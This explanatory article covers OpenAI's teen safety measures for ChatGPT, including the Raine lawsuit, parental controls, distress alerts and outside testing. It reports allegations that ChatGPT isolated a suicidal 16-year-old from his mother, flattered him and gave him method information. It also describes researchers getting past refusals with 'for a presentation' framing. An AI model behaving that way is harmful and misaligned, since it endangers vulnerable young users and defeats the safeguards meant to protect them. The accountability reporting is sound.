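# OpenAI's protections for teenagers in ChatGPT, from parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

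## How ChatGPT treated teenagers before September 2025, and what changed it

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI. A user types or speaks a message, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) generates a reply. The same app explains quadratic equations, drafts job applications and answers messages about loneliness. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as one product for everyone old enough to hold an account, and for almost three years teenagers used much the same version as adults.

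Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI gave parents settings they could manage, began alerting some of them when a teenager seemed to be in danger, wrote separate rules for answering minors, and built a system that estimates which users are under 18. On 18 August 2026 it combined these measures into ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the app that it applies automatically to accounts whose users are stated or estimated to be 13 to 17. During this period, bereaved families were suing the company and officials were questioning it.

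By August 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Many teenagers used it for homework, and some also used it for conversation. Common Sense Media, a group that studies and rates technology for families, found that more than 70 per cent of American teenagers were turning to AI chatbots for companionship and that half used AI companions regularly, according to the Associated Press article *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Those figures cover all chatbots, including ones designed to act as friends or romantic partners, so they overstate how many teenagers used ChatGPT this way. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in July 2025 that "people rely on ChatGPT too much" and described young people who felt unable to make any decision without consulting it.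 He said the company was still trying to work out what to do about that.

### The rules in mid-2025

On paper, users under 18 needed permission from a parent or legal guardian to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), which took effect on 11 December 2024 and covered users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, set this rule and a minimum age of 13, or higher where a country's law required it. The terms also required users to give accurate information when they registered and prohibited them from bypassing any "protective measures or safety mitigations".

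The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI neither verified users' ages nor recorded parental consent. To open an account, a user only had to enter a date of birth that made them at least 13, so a younger child could lie about the year and a teenager could sign up without a parent knowing. O'Brien and Ortutay noted that Instagram and other platforms popular with teenagers had by then begun more serious age checks, often because regulations required them, and were steering children into restricted accounts.

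Teenagers using ChatGPT had roughly the same safeguards as adults. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users". Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and point people towards a crisis line (988 in the United States). Classifiers, separate programs that score text for dangerous content, blocked some of the unsafe replies that the models produced despite this training. The app also suggested a break during very long sessions.

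ChatGPT treated teenagers nearly the same as adults. OpenAI said that it had begun adding protections for users it knew were under 18, and that its classifiers blocked more for minors. But it had little evidence of a user's age beyond the birth date the user had typed. Parents had no settings to adjust. When a user talked about suicide, the safeguards worked only within the conversation. OpenAI's human reviewers looked at users who seemed to be planning to hurt other people and could refer an imminent threat to the police, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy.

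It is hard to say how much the extra protections helped in practice, but one test from that summer is discouraging. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and gave ChatGPT a prepared list of 20 prompts about mental health, eating disorders and drugs. The chatbot usually gave warnings, and often a crisis line, before giving detailed and dangerous advice. When it refused, the researchers could generally get an answer by saying the material was for a presentation or a friend. When one invented boy asked about alcohol, O'Brien and Ortutay reported, ChatGPT appeared to ignore both his registered birthdate and the obvious hints of his age in his messages. The researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous.

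The campaigners wrote those prompts to probe for failures, so the result shows what a persistent teenager could obtain but doesn't measure how often ordinary use would produce it. Common Sense Media, which looked at the product as a whole, rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, safer than chatbots designed to play characters or romantic partners. The finding about the birthdate is still damaging, however the prompts were chosen, because the birthdate was the one fact about age that OpenAI had asked for, and it made no visible difference in that conversation.

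### Raine v. OpenAI

These gaps came to public attention through the case of Adam Raine, a California high school student who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents then searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Altman in the Superior Court in San Francisco. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A Florida mother had already sued another chatbot maker, Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, in 2024, and the judge had let most of her claims go ahead.

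According to *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, then asked it about universities and California's driving rules. In late autumn he began to write about feeling numb and anxious, and in December about suicide. The family say that over the following months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from opening up to his mother, and gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources. They say it also offered to help him write a farewell letter, and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

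They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent in designing it and in failing to warn anyone. They point first to features that they say fostered dependence: a memory that stored personal details from one chat to the next, human-sounding expressions of sympathy, and sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with and flatter its user. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had at one stage become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

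A second allegation bears more directly on the protections OpenAI later built. The Raines say the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory included his age, 16. Yet no safeguard ended a conversation or told his parents, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. The family filed before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, so their lawyers probably obtained the scores by running the messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that the company offers to software developers. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what its systems registered at the time. The technology also failed to detect any self-harm risk in the last image Adam uploaded,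 which scored zero.

The Raines allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also cite OpenAI's own test results. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time when testers asked one harmful question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it over several rounds of conversation, which is how people actually use a chatbot, the figure fell to 73.5 per cent. This is perhaps the hardest point in the complaint for OpenAI to dispute, because it doesn't depend on how Adam's chats are interpreted.

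The family later expanded its case. Raine and Raine, in *First Amended Complaint*, allege that OpenAI twice loosened its written instructions on self-harm. They say that five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced a rule of outright refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, they allege, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines connect the February change with a steep rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing is consistent with their claim, but a boy whose condition was worsening might have written more under either rule. Flat refusal can also harm someone who has finally said how they feel.

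The parents asked for damages and a court order requiring safeguards on ChatGPT. In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The company's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his appeals.

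OpenAI's filing also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It cited the terms of use, which required Adam, who was under 18, to have a parent's consent and barred users from getting round protective measures. The terms also told users not to rely on the chatbot's output as a sole source of truth, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

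The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Raines concede in their complaint that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, so the chats could contain both a hundred referrals and months of harmful replies. The main dispute is over whether a referral fulfils the company's duty when the conversation then continues, and whether the conversation made the difference to a boy who was already ill. Outsiders could not settle those questions in November. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a California court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding.

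The argument based on the terms looks weaker, at least as a matter of common sense. OpenAI was relying on a parental consent requirement, but it had created no way for parents to give consent or for the company to enforce the requirement.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its post on helping people in distress on the day the Raines sued. The company did not name Adam, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak earlier than planned. It admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line the first time someone mentioned suicide, but many messages later produce an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and so failed to block a reply.

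This mattered for teenagers because a young person who confides in a chatbot every night for months has the kind of long conversations in which the training held up worst. OpenAI said it was working on the problem. By late October, according to The Decoder, it was reporting that an updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer and harder conversations. That figure comes from OpenAI's own testing, although outside clinicians reviewed some of the answers.

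In its August post, OpenAI said only that parental controls would come "soon". A week later, on 2 September, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that they would arrive within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's by email invitation, influence how ChatGPT responded, switch off features such as memory and chat history, and be notified when the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. OpenAI also planned to pass some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer on a problem before answering and which, in its tests, followed safety rules more consistently. It described these plans as part of a 120-day programme, with advice from a council of experts on youth development and mental health.

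The third statement came on 16 September, when Altman published a post entitled "Teen safety, freedom, and privacy". OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out the plan that followed from it. When its principles conflicted, OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. It would build a system to estimate whether a user was over or under 18, send under-18s to a more restricted ChatGPT, and treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor until they proved otherwise. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID*, Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for an identity document in some cases or countries, and he acknowledged that this would compromise adults' privacy.

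The ranking had an immediate effect. On 26 August OpenAI had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Three weeks later it said that it might involve law enforcement if a teenager was in acute distress and it could not reach a parent. It also added blackout hours, later called quiet hours, during which a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Age prediction had no launch date, and until it arrived OpenAI described parental controls as "the most reliable way" for families to shape a teenager's use. The controls could only help a teenager whose parent knew about the account and whose account was linked.

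### The officials

State and federal officials were pressing the company during the same weeks. On 25 August, the day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general wrote to a group of AI companies, including OpenAI, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI alone, citing deaths connected with its chatbot and saying that its safeguards had not worked. The second letter carried more weight because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware, and both attorneys general were then reviewing its plan to restructure as a business.

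On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's maker. It asked how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, how they enforced their own age limits, and what they told parents. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel a company to answer questions without first accusing it of breaking the law.

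On 16 September, the day of Altman's post, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents and researchers. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told senators that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to what he called a suicide coach. Torney (2025), testifying for Common Sense Media, said that AI chatbots, "including Meta AI and others", posed unacceptable risks to children and teenagers, and that documented harm had already occurred.

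Some of the dates support reading OpenAI's announcements as a response to these events, though the company says it had begun work on family features earlier in 2025. On 2 September, it set a deadline for parental controls. This was before the FTC's orders and the hearing, so neither can have prompted the controls. The lawsuit and the first attorneys general's letter more plausibly explain the haste. OpenAI published its ranking of safety over privacy on the day of the hearing, and surely intended senators to read it. No official had yet ordered OpenAI to change anything, so the company chose the measures itself and could also choose their limits.

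### The measures by date

Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem with questions and steps instead of giving the answer, had been available since July 2025. The rest followed in this order.

- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI launched parental controls for linked accounts, including quiet hours.
- **29 September 2025:** It began sending safety notifications to linked parents when it detected possible self-harm.
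- **27 October 2025:** In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported a model update for users in distress, made with more than 170 mental health experts.
- **November 2025:** It published its Teen Safety Blueprint, a statement of policy on AI and young people.
- **18 December 2025:** It added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.
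- **January 2026:** It began rolling out age prediction, with age verification for adults whom the system wrongly took for minors.
- **7 May 2026:** It started OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) with an alert to a chosen friend or relative, for adults only.
- **18 August 2026:** With OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it launched the teen version and added study hours, homework reminders, warnings before uploading sensitive images, and parental notifications about eating disorders.

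## Giving parents controls over a linked account

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, within the month it had promised. Parents could now restrict what ChatGPT did on a teenager's account once their accounts were linked. OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had worked with Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had written to complain about its safeguards weeks earlier.

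### Linking and unlinking

Either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other must accept before anything changes. A parent, who needs their own ChatGPT account, opens the settings menu, chooses "Add family member" and enters the teenager's email address or phone number. ChatGPT then sends the teenager a link. At launch this worked only on the web, with the mobile app to follow, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*.

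According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of 1 August 2026, an adult can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one adult at a time. If a teenager has two parents, only one of them can manage the settings and receive alerts. The instructions include no step for proving that the adult is the teenager's parent or guardian, so OpenAI relies on each person recognising the other and accepting the link.

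Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT turns on extra limits on sensitive content and signs the parent up for safety notifications. The teenager's name appears under "Family members" in the parent's settings, and selecting it opens a page of switches. The teenager can see these settings but cannot change them while the accounts remain linked.

Parents cannot see the teenager's conversations, either live or afterwards. Platformer, which interviewed OpenAI on launch day, reported in *ChatGPT adds parental controls* that the company would withhold the teenager's actual prompts even after a safety alert. A worried parent could ask OpenAI for more detail, such as the times of the conversations or whether the teenager had looked into a particular method of self-harm. At launch, Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* wrongly suggested that an alert would let parents read the chats,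 saying that they would have no access to the chat history "unless your child says something that triggers a safety notification".

Either person can end the link at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a later version of the help page, the parent can then no longer manage the teenager's settings or receive safety notifications about the account. Restoring the link requires a new invitation and acceptance.

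In 2025, OpenAI applied the extra content limits only to linked accounts, so a teenager without a link did not get them. After it began estimating users' ages in January 2026, OpenAI could apply teen protections to an account with no parent attached. A teenager who unlinked could then keep the content limits, but nobody could set quiet hours for the account and no parent would hear about an emergency.

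The link also ends when OpenAI concludes that the account holder is 18 or older. The company notifies both people, removes the controls and turns off the teen protections. If it mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the parent loses the controls even though neither person chose to unlink. According to the help page, age verification can correct the mistake, but the account holder has to complete it. The parent can only send another invitation, which the teenager would have to accept.

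### Why the teenager has to agree

This arrangement leaves a lot of power with the teenager, who can refuse the link, end it later and keep every conversation private. In Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, said the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy against giving parents enough information to act and start a conversation. She described the balance to Platformer as "enough information to take action while preserving some teen privacy".

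There is a good argument for not letting parents read the chats. Platformer gave the example of a queer teenager who is thinking about self-harm partly because their family is unsupportive. Sending that teenager's exact words to the family could make things worse. Teenagers who expect a parent to read everything may also stop writing honestly, which would make OpenAI's systems less likely to detect a crisis.

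Parents learn almost nothing about their teenager's use of ChatGPT between setting up the controls and receiving an alert. None of the settings OpenAI offered by August 2026 showed how often or how long a teenager used it. OpenAI could have offered a daily count without breaking its promise about privacy. Such a count would have shown Adam Raine's parents how steeply his use was rising without revealing what he wrote.

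The consent requirement is harder to judge. OpenAI had no record of who a user's parents were, so the teenager's acceptance was the main sign that the person asking to manage the account had a right to. Without it, a stranger who knew a teenager's email address might have tried to take over the settings. But requiring consent also means the controls reach only some families. Common Sense Media (2025) pointed out that the protections work only when parents know they exist, take the time to link accounts and get their teenager's permission. A teenager who is hiding something from their parents has a reason to refuse. Adam's parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT, so they would have had no particular reason to send an invitation.

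The best argument for letting teenagers unlink their accounts is that a teenager who feels trapped in a restricted account can find another chatbot. Platformer raised this problem about blocked content, which teenagers may look for elsewhere. Letting teenagers unlink and notifying the parent at least starts a conversation. But the parent learns that the link has ended only after the alerts have stopped, and does not learn from the notice whether the teenager was annoyed by a bedtime limit or in serious trouble. A delay before unlinking took effect would have been safer for a teenager in crisis, though it would also have limited the teenager's freedom to leave.

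### What parents could change

Parents had six settings at launch and nine by 1 August 2026. OpenAI added Study Mode on 13 July, and it also added two controls for ChatGPT Work, a part of the product that can run code and visit websites on the user's behalf.

OpenAI did not publish a full list of defaults in September 2025. It said the limits on sensitive content would turn on automatically, and it showed the other switches in a picture of a fictional family's settings. So the launch column in this table records the settings in that picture, and the last column gives the defaults stated on the August help page.

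| Setting | What it controls | Shown at launch | Default, 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra limits on graphic and other age-inappropriate material | On | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Whether OpenAI may use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On | Off |
| Reference saved memories | Whether ChatGPT uses stored details about the teenager in its replies | On | On |
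| Voice Mode | Whether the teenager can use ChatGPT by voice | On | On |
| Image generation | Whether the teenager can create and edit images | Off | On |
| Quiet hours | A period when the account cannot use ChatGPT | Off | Off |
| Study Mode | Whether new chats in the main app start with guided learning | Not listed | Off |
| Codex network access | Whether code run by ChatGPT Work can reach websites and other online services | Not listed | On |
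| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites in its built-in browser | Not listed | On |

The picture showed image generation turned off, but this was probably the fictional parent's choice, not the default. At the time, Consumer Reports told parents to turn it off themselves if they wanted to block it.

**Reduce sensitive content** covers graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. For example, it should stop ChatGPT from explaining the "Tide Pod challenge", an internet dare involving laundry detergent capsules. OpenAI said it chose the categories after reviewing research on how teenagers develop, and Jonas mentioned weaker impulse control and greater sensitivity about body image between 13 and 17.

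A parent can turn the setting off, but this does not make the account an adult one. OpenAI may still treat the user as under 18 and apply other teen protections, feature limits and safety systems. The company uses "may" both there and in OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, and neither page lists which protections remain. Presumably the rules against self-harm instructions remain because they also apply to adults, and the Under-18 Principles remain because they depend on the user's age, not this setting. But a parent deciding whether a 17-year-old can do without the extra limits has to guess what turning the setting off would change.

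**Saved memories**, which the Raines blame in part for Adam's dependence on ChatGPT, divided the people advising parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media accepted that memory could create a false sense of intimacy, but his organisation still suggested leaving it on. Memory helps a student revising over several sessions, and Torney said it might help OpenAI spot signs of distress that build up across separate chats. The argument for leaving it on depends on OpenAI actually using the longer record to detect distress. Torney told Consumer Reports that reasonable parents could come to different conclusions. Tekin, interviewed by PolitiFact, recommended that parents disable memory.

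Parents can turn off **image generation**. Consumer Reports warned that a teenager could use it to make sexual or violent pictures, or to edit photographs of themselves in ways that worsen a distorted body image. Turning it off also blocks harmless uses, such as making a school poster.

The **model training** setting concerns privacy more than safety, and OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of its default. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company told European online-safety organisations in April 2026 that training was on unless someone turned it off. The August help page listed it as off, and the later version lists it as on. OpenAI may have changed the default twice, or the August page may have been wrong. Parents who care about this can check the switch itself.

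**The two ChatGPT Work controls** are independent, so turning off one does not cut ChatGPT off from the internet. Turning off Codex network access stops code from connecting to online services, but the built-in browser can still open websites, and search and plug-ins have their own controls.

Changes to any of the settings can also take time to work, and some affect only conversations started afterwards. If a parent turns on a restriction because they are worried about a chat their teenager has been confiding in for weeks, the restriction may not affect that chat.

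### Quiet hours

Quiet hours is the only one of the nine settings that completely blocks a teenager's access to ChatGPT. The parent chooses a start and end time, and between them the teenager cannot use the app, including ChatGPT Work, from the linked account.

Until the August launch, a parent could set only one blocked period. They could block ChatGPT overnight, but could not also block it in the middle of the school day while allowing it at breakfast. They also could not limit total time, so a teenager could still spend hours a day on ChatGPT outside the blocked period.

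The setting was also off until a parent turned it on. A parent who linked accounts and changed nothing else got the content limits and safety notifications, but no time limit. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a campaign group for children's online safety, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that companies should build in a time limit that parents can then change. This seems right for a product used by children whose parents may never open the settings page, though it would be hard to choose one limit that suits both a 13-year-old playing with images at midnight and a 17-year-old finishing an essay.

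### Sora, group chats and the Atlas browser

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025, a day after it launched parental controls. It extended the controls to the new app. Parents could use ChatGPT to choose a non-personalised Sora feed, decide whether their teenager could send and receive direct messages, and control whether videos played in an uninterrupted scroll.

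These settings covered how a teenager watched videos and exchanged messages, but did little about what the teenager made or how other people used the teenager's face. Sora's "cameos" feature let users upload their face and voice to put in videos, and share them for others to use. Common Sense Media rated the app an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers in October 2025. It noted that parents could not see what their child was creating or who had access to the child's cameo, and received no alerts about worrying material.

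Evidence that parents can control group chats is limited. A commercial guide to parental controls from AirDroid lists group chats and location sharing among the features a parent can disable, and dates the location control to early 2026. Neither is among the nine settings on OpenAI's August page.

Sora and OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, are also missing from that list. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* covers both, but it describes defaults for teenagers rather than controls for parents. In Atlas, safe search hides explicit links from teenagers. In Sora, OpenAI filters additional content, does not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults and turns off infinite scroll. As of August 2026, OpenAI's main instructions for parents covered only ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work.

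### How the controls held up

When OpenAI launched the controls, it warned that someone determined could get around them. The basic problem is that the settings apply to an account, not to a person or a device. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, told PolitiFact that such controls work only if the parent and child are both logged in and their accounts are connected. A teenager who uses ChatGPT outside the linked account is not covered by the restrictions. The parent might not find out, because OpenAI sends its notice when a teenager unlinks the accounts, and here they would still be linked.

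Zhu tested the controls for the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, using a simulated teenager's account (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*). Some safeguards worked as intended, but Zhu also found delays in enforcement, exposure to risky content and weak age checks. The institute concluded in November 2025 that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026).

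Zhu raised a less-discussed concern about purchases made inside the chat. OpenAI announced the parental controls at about the same time as a feature for buying products through ChatGPT. Neither the original six settings nor the later nine included one for spending.

Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the controls, and Torney had called them "a good starting point" in the company's launch announcement. But the organisation's own assessment, published on 23 October 2025, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, which was worse than the "moderate risk" rating it had given before the controls existed. The rating covered the whole product, so it doesn't mean that the controls made ChatGPT more dangerous. The organisation's main worry was teenagers using ChatGPT for emotional support, particularly in long conversations. It described the new safety features as meaningful progress but said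 that determined teenagers could easily get around them.

The most serious finding was that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours later in Common Sense Media's tests. Consumer Reports had told parents to expect a notification within hours. Torney told Engadget that in testing, which Engadget dated to November, the wait ranged from 24 hours to more than 48, and that sometimes no alert came at all, even after explicit messages. The conversations were staged, and Common Sense Media did not publish the number of them in its summary, so the tests can't establish how long a typical family would have waited. But they show that in the first weeks, a parent could link accounts, leave everything switched on and still not hear about a crisis until at least a day later.

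Several critics thought that even controls that worked perfectly would wrongly make parents responsible for protecting teenagers. Emily Cherkin, who has two teenagers and campaigns for more careful use of technology in schools, told Consumer Reports that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents". Platformer compared managing the settings of teenagers' apps to a part-time job, because the apps and their risks keep changing. Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, called the new measures "a kind of retrofitting".

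OpenAI in effect answered that the controls were a first step. It was already building the age prediction system, which would apply teen protections without a parent having to set them up. That answers part of the complaint, since content limits can work automatically, but quiet hours and safety notifications still needed an adult with a linked account.

### How many families used them

OpenAI had published no figure for linked accounts by 17 August 2026, almost eleven months after the launch. It came closest at the April meeting with European online-safety organisations, where it reported "good engagement from families" and said it was keen to reach more parents. The meeting notes include a figure for the service as a whole, around 900 million weekly users, but none for linked accounts.

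Uptake may have been low. Golin told Engadget that parents "overwhelmingly" do not use technology companies' oversight tools, partly because the tools are hard to find. Setting up ChatGPT's controls also took more than changing a setting on a child's phone, since the parent had to have an account and the teenager had to agree. But Golin was speaking about such tools in general, and the publicity around the Raine case may have made parents more willing to try ChatGPT's controls.

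To judge whether the controls were reaching the teenagers who needed them, outsiders would need more than the total number of linked accounts. They would need to know what share of teen accounts were linked to a parent, how many links lasted beyond the first few months, and how often teenagers rather than parents ended them. OpenAI could work out all three from its account records.

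## Alerting a parent when a teenager may be in danger

Safety notifications are the part of the parental controls through which parents can learn how a teenager is doing. At first, OpenAI sent them only for signs of serious self-harm risk. In July 2026, it also began sending them when it banned a linked teenager's account over violence. In both cases, OpenAI staff review a private conversation and decide whether a parent needs to know about it.

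### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to her mother's tells ChatGPT that she wants to end her life. ChatGPT should respond with sympathy and a crisis line, as it would for an adult. Automated systems also check her prompts for signs of self-harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools OpenAI uses to find dangerous activity in general, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. OpenAI also said in it that some risks show up only over time, because a message that looks harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several separate ones.

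If the systems flag the girl's messages, a small team of specially trained reviewers decides whether she shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI does not define "acute distress" on its help page for parents, but the threshold for alerting a parent is higher than the one for offering a crisis line. *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* (Belanger, 2025) noted that OpenAI warned parents on its resource page that they would not always be told when ChatGPT directed a teenager to outside help after the teenager expressed an intent to self-harm.

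If the reviewers find acute distress, OpenAI contacts the mother by email, text message or a push alert on her phone. She can opt out of these messages. OpenAI says it tells her what kind of concern it detected, gives her links to crisis helplines and other advice, and explains how to reach its support staff. The message leaves out what her daughter wrote and how ChatGPT replied.

The published steps do not include telling the girl before OpenAI alerts her mother. In Trusted Contact, the version for adults, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the person they chose, and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves. A similar warning would let a teenager speak to the parent first, which many would surely prefer, but it would also give a teenager who wanted to stop the alert time to unlink the accounts.

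### False alarms and missed crises

The system can go wrong by alerting a parent whose teenager is in no danger, or by failing to alert one whose teenager is. In *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian site's copy of the post that launched parental controls, OpenAI admitted that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent so they can step in".

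The reasoning is that a false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation, while a missed crisis can end in a death. But a teenager whose bleak poem triggers an alert may feel betrayed, and a parent who receives several mistaken alerts may start to ignore them.

False alarms are also hard to avoid, because few users are in crisis in any given week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. At that rate, 100,000 accounts would include about 150 such users. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates, but a hypothetical detector might catch 90 per cent of those users and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so nearly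 nine in ten flags would be wrong. This is why OpenAI has people check the flags before it writes to a parent, and those reviewers have to discard the false alarms without discarding the real cases.

Review also takes time. In September 2025, more than two dozen suicide-prevention experts, including clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal crises, wrote an open letter to OpenAI. As Belanger reported, they said that the most dangerous crises are often temporary, "typically resolving within 24–48 hours", and that systems which bring in other people during that window can prevent deaths. This is probably the best clinical argument for alerting parents, but it also means that an alert arriving two days later may miss the period when it was most needed.

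In Common Sense Media's tests in autumn 2025, alerts often took more than 24 hours to arrive. The group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested the system again between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Using an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, testers sent 990 prompts about 13 clinical conditions. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 541 of these prompts called for crisis resources. The parent's account received two notifications, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.

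Two alerts for 541 prompts isn't a miss rate, because OpenAI never promised an alert for every message that calls for a crisis line, and all the prompts came from one imaginary child, whose parent would not need hundreds of separate warnings. The delays are harder to excuse. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it aimed to review Trusted Contact notifications in under an hour. A three-day wait is far longer than that, and longer than the whole window the clinicians described.

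These tests were designed to find missed crises, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. OpenAI could measure both from its own records, for example by having clinicians recheck a sample of the conversations its reviewers dismissed and the ones they passed on. By 17 August 2026, it had not published how many alerts it had sent, how many were mistaken or how long they took.

### When no parent answers

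A parent might not read an alert in time if they are asleep, on a flight or ignoring messages from an app they rarely use. If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, OpenAI has no parent to contact.

OpenAI quickly reversed its policy of keeping the police out of self-harm cases, but the new policy stalled. On 16 September 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not, "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". In its product announcement the same day, OpenAI said only that it might contact the authorities. Fox News quoted Altman calling the idea "very reasonable" when a young person is talking seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He accepted that it would mean some loss of privacy.

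When the notifications went live two weeks later, OpenAI said it was still working on "the right process and circumstances" for contacting the police or other emergency services, such as when there was an imminent threat to life and OpenAI couldn't reach a parent. It promised to share only the information responders would need to protect the teenager.

What OpenAI published over the following year showed little sign of that process. Its April 2026 post on community safety said it notified the police about an imminent and credible risk of harm "to others". For users at risk of harming themselves, the post described crisis lines, encouragement to seek emergency help and, for linked teenagers, a message to a parent. The August 2026 help page also described no step after the message to the parent. Neither document explained how long OpenAI would wait for a parent to respond, or how it would know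 that a parent had seen the alert. OpenAI may have called emergency services in some cases without saying so, but families could not have relied on it to do so.

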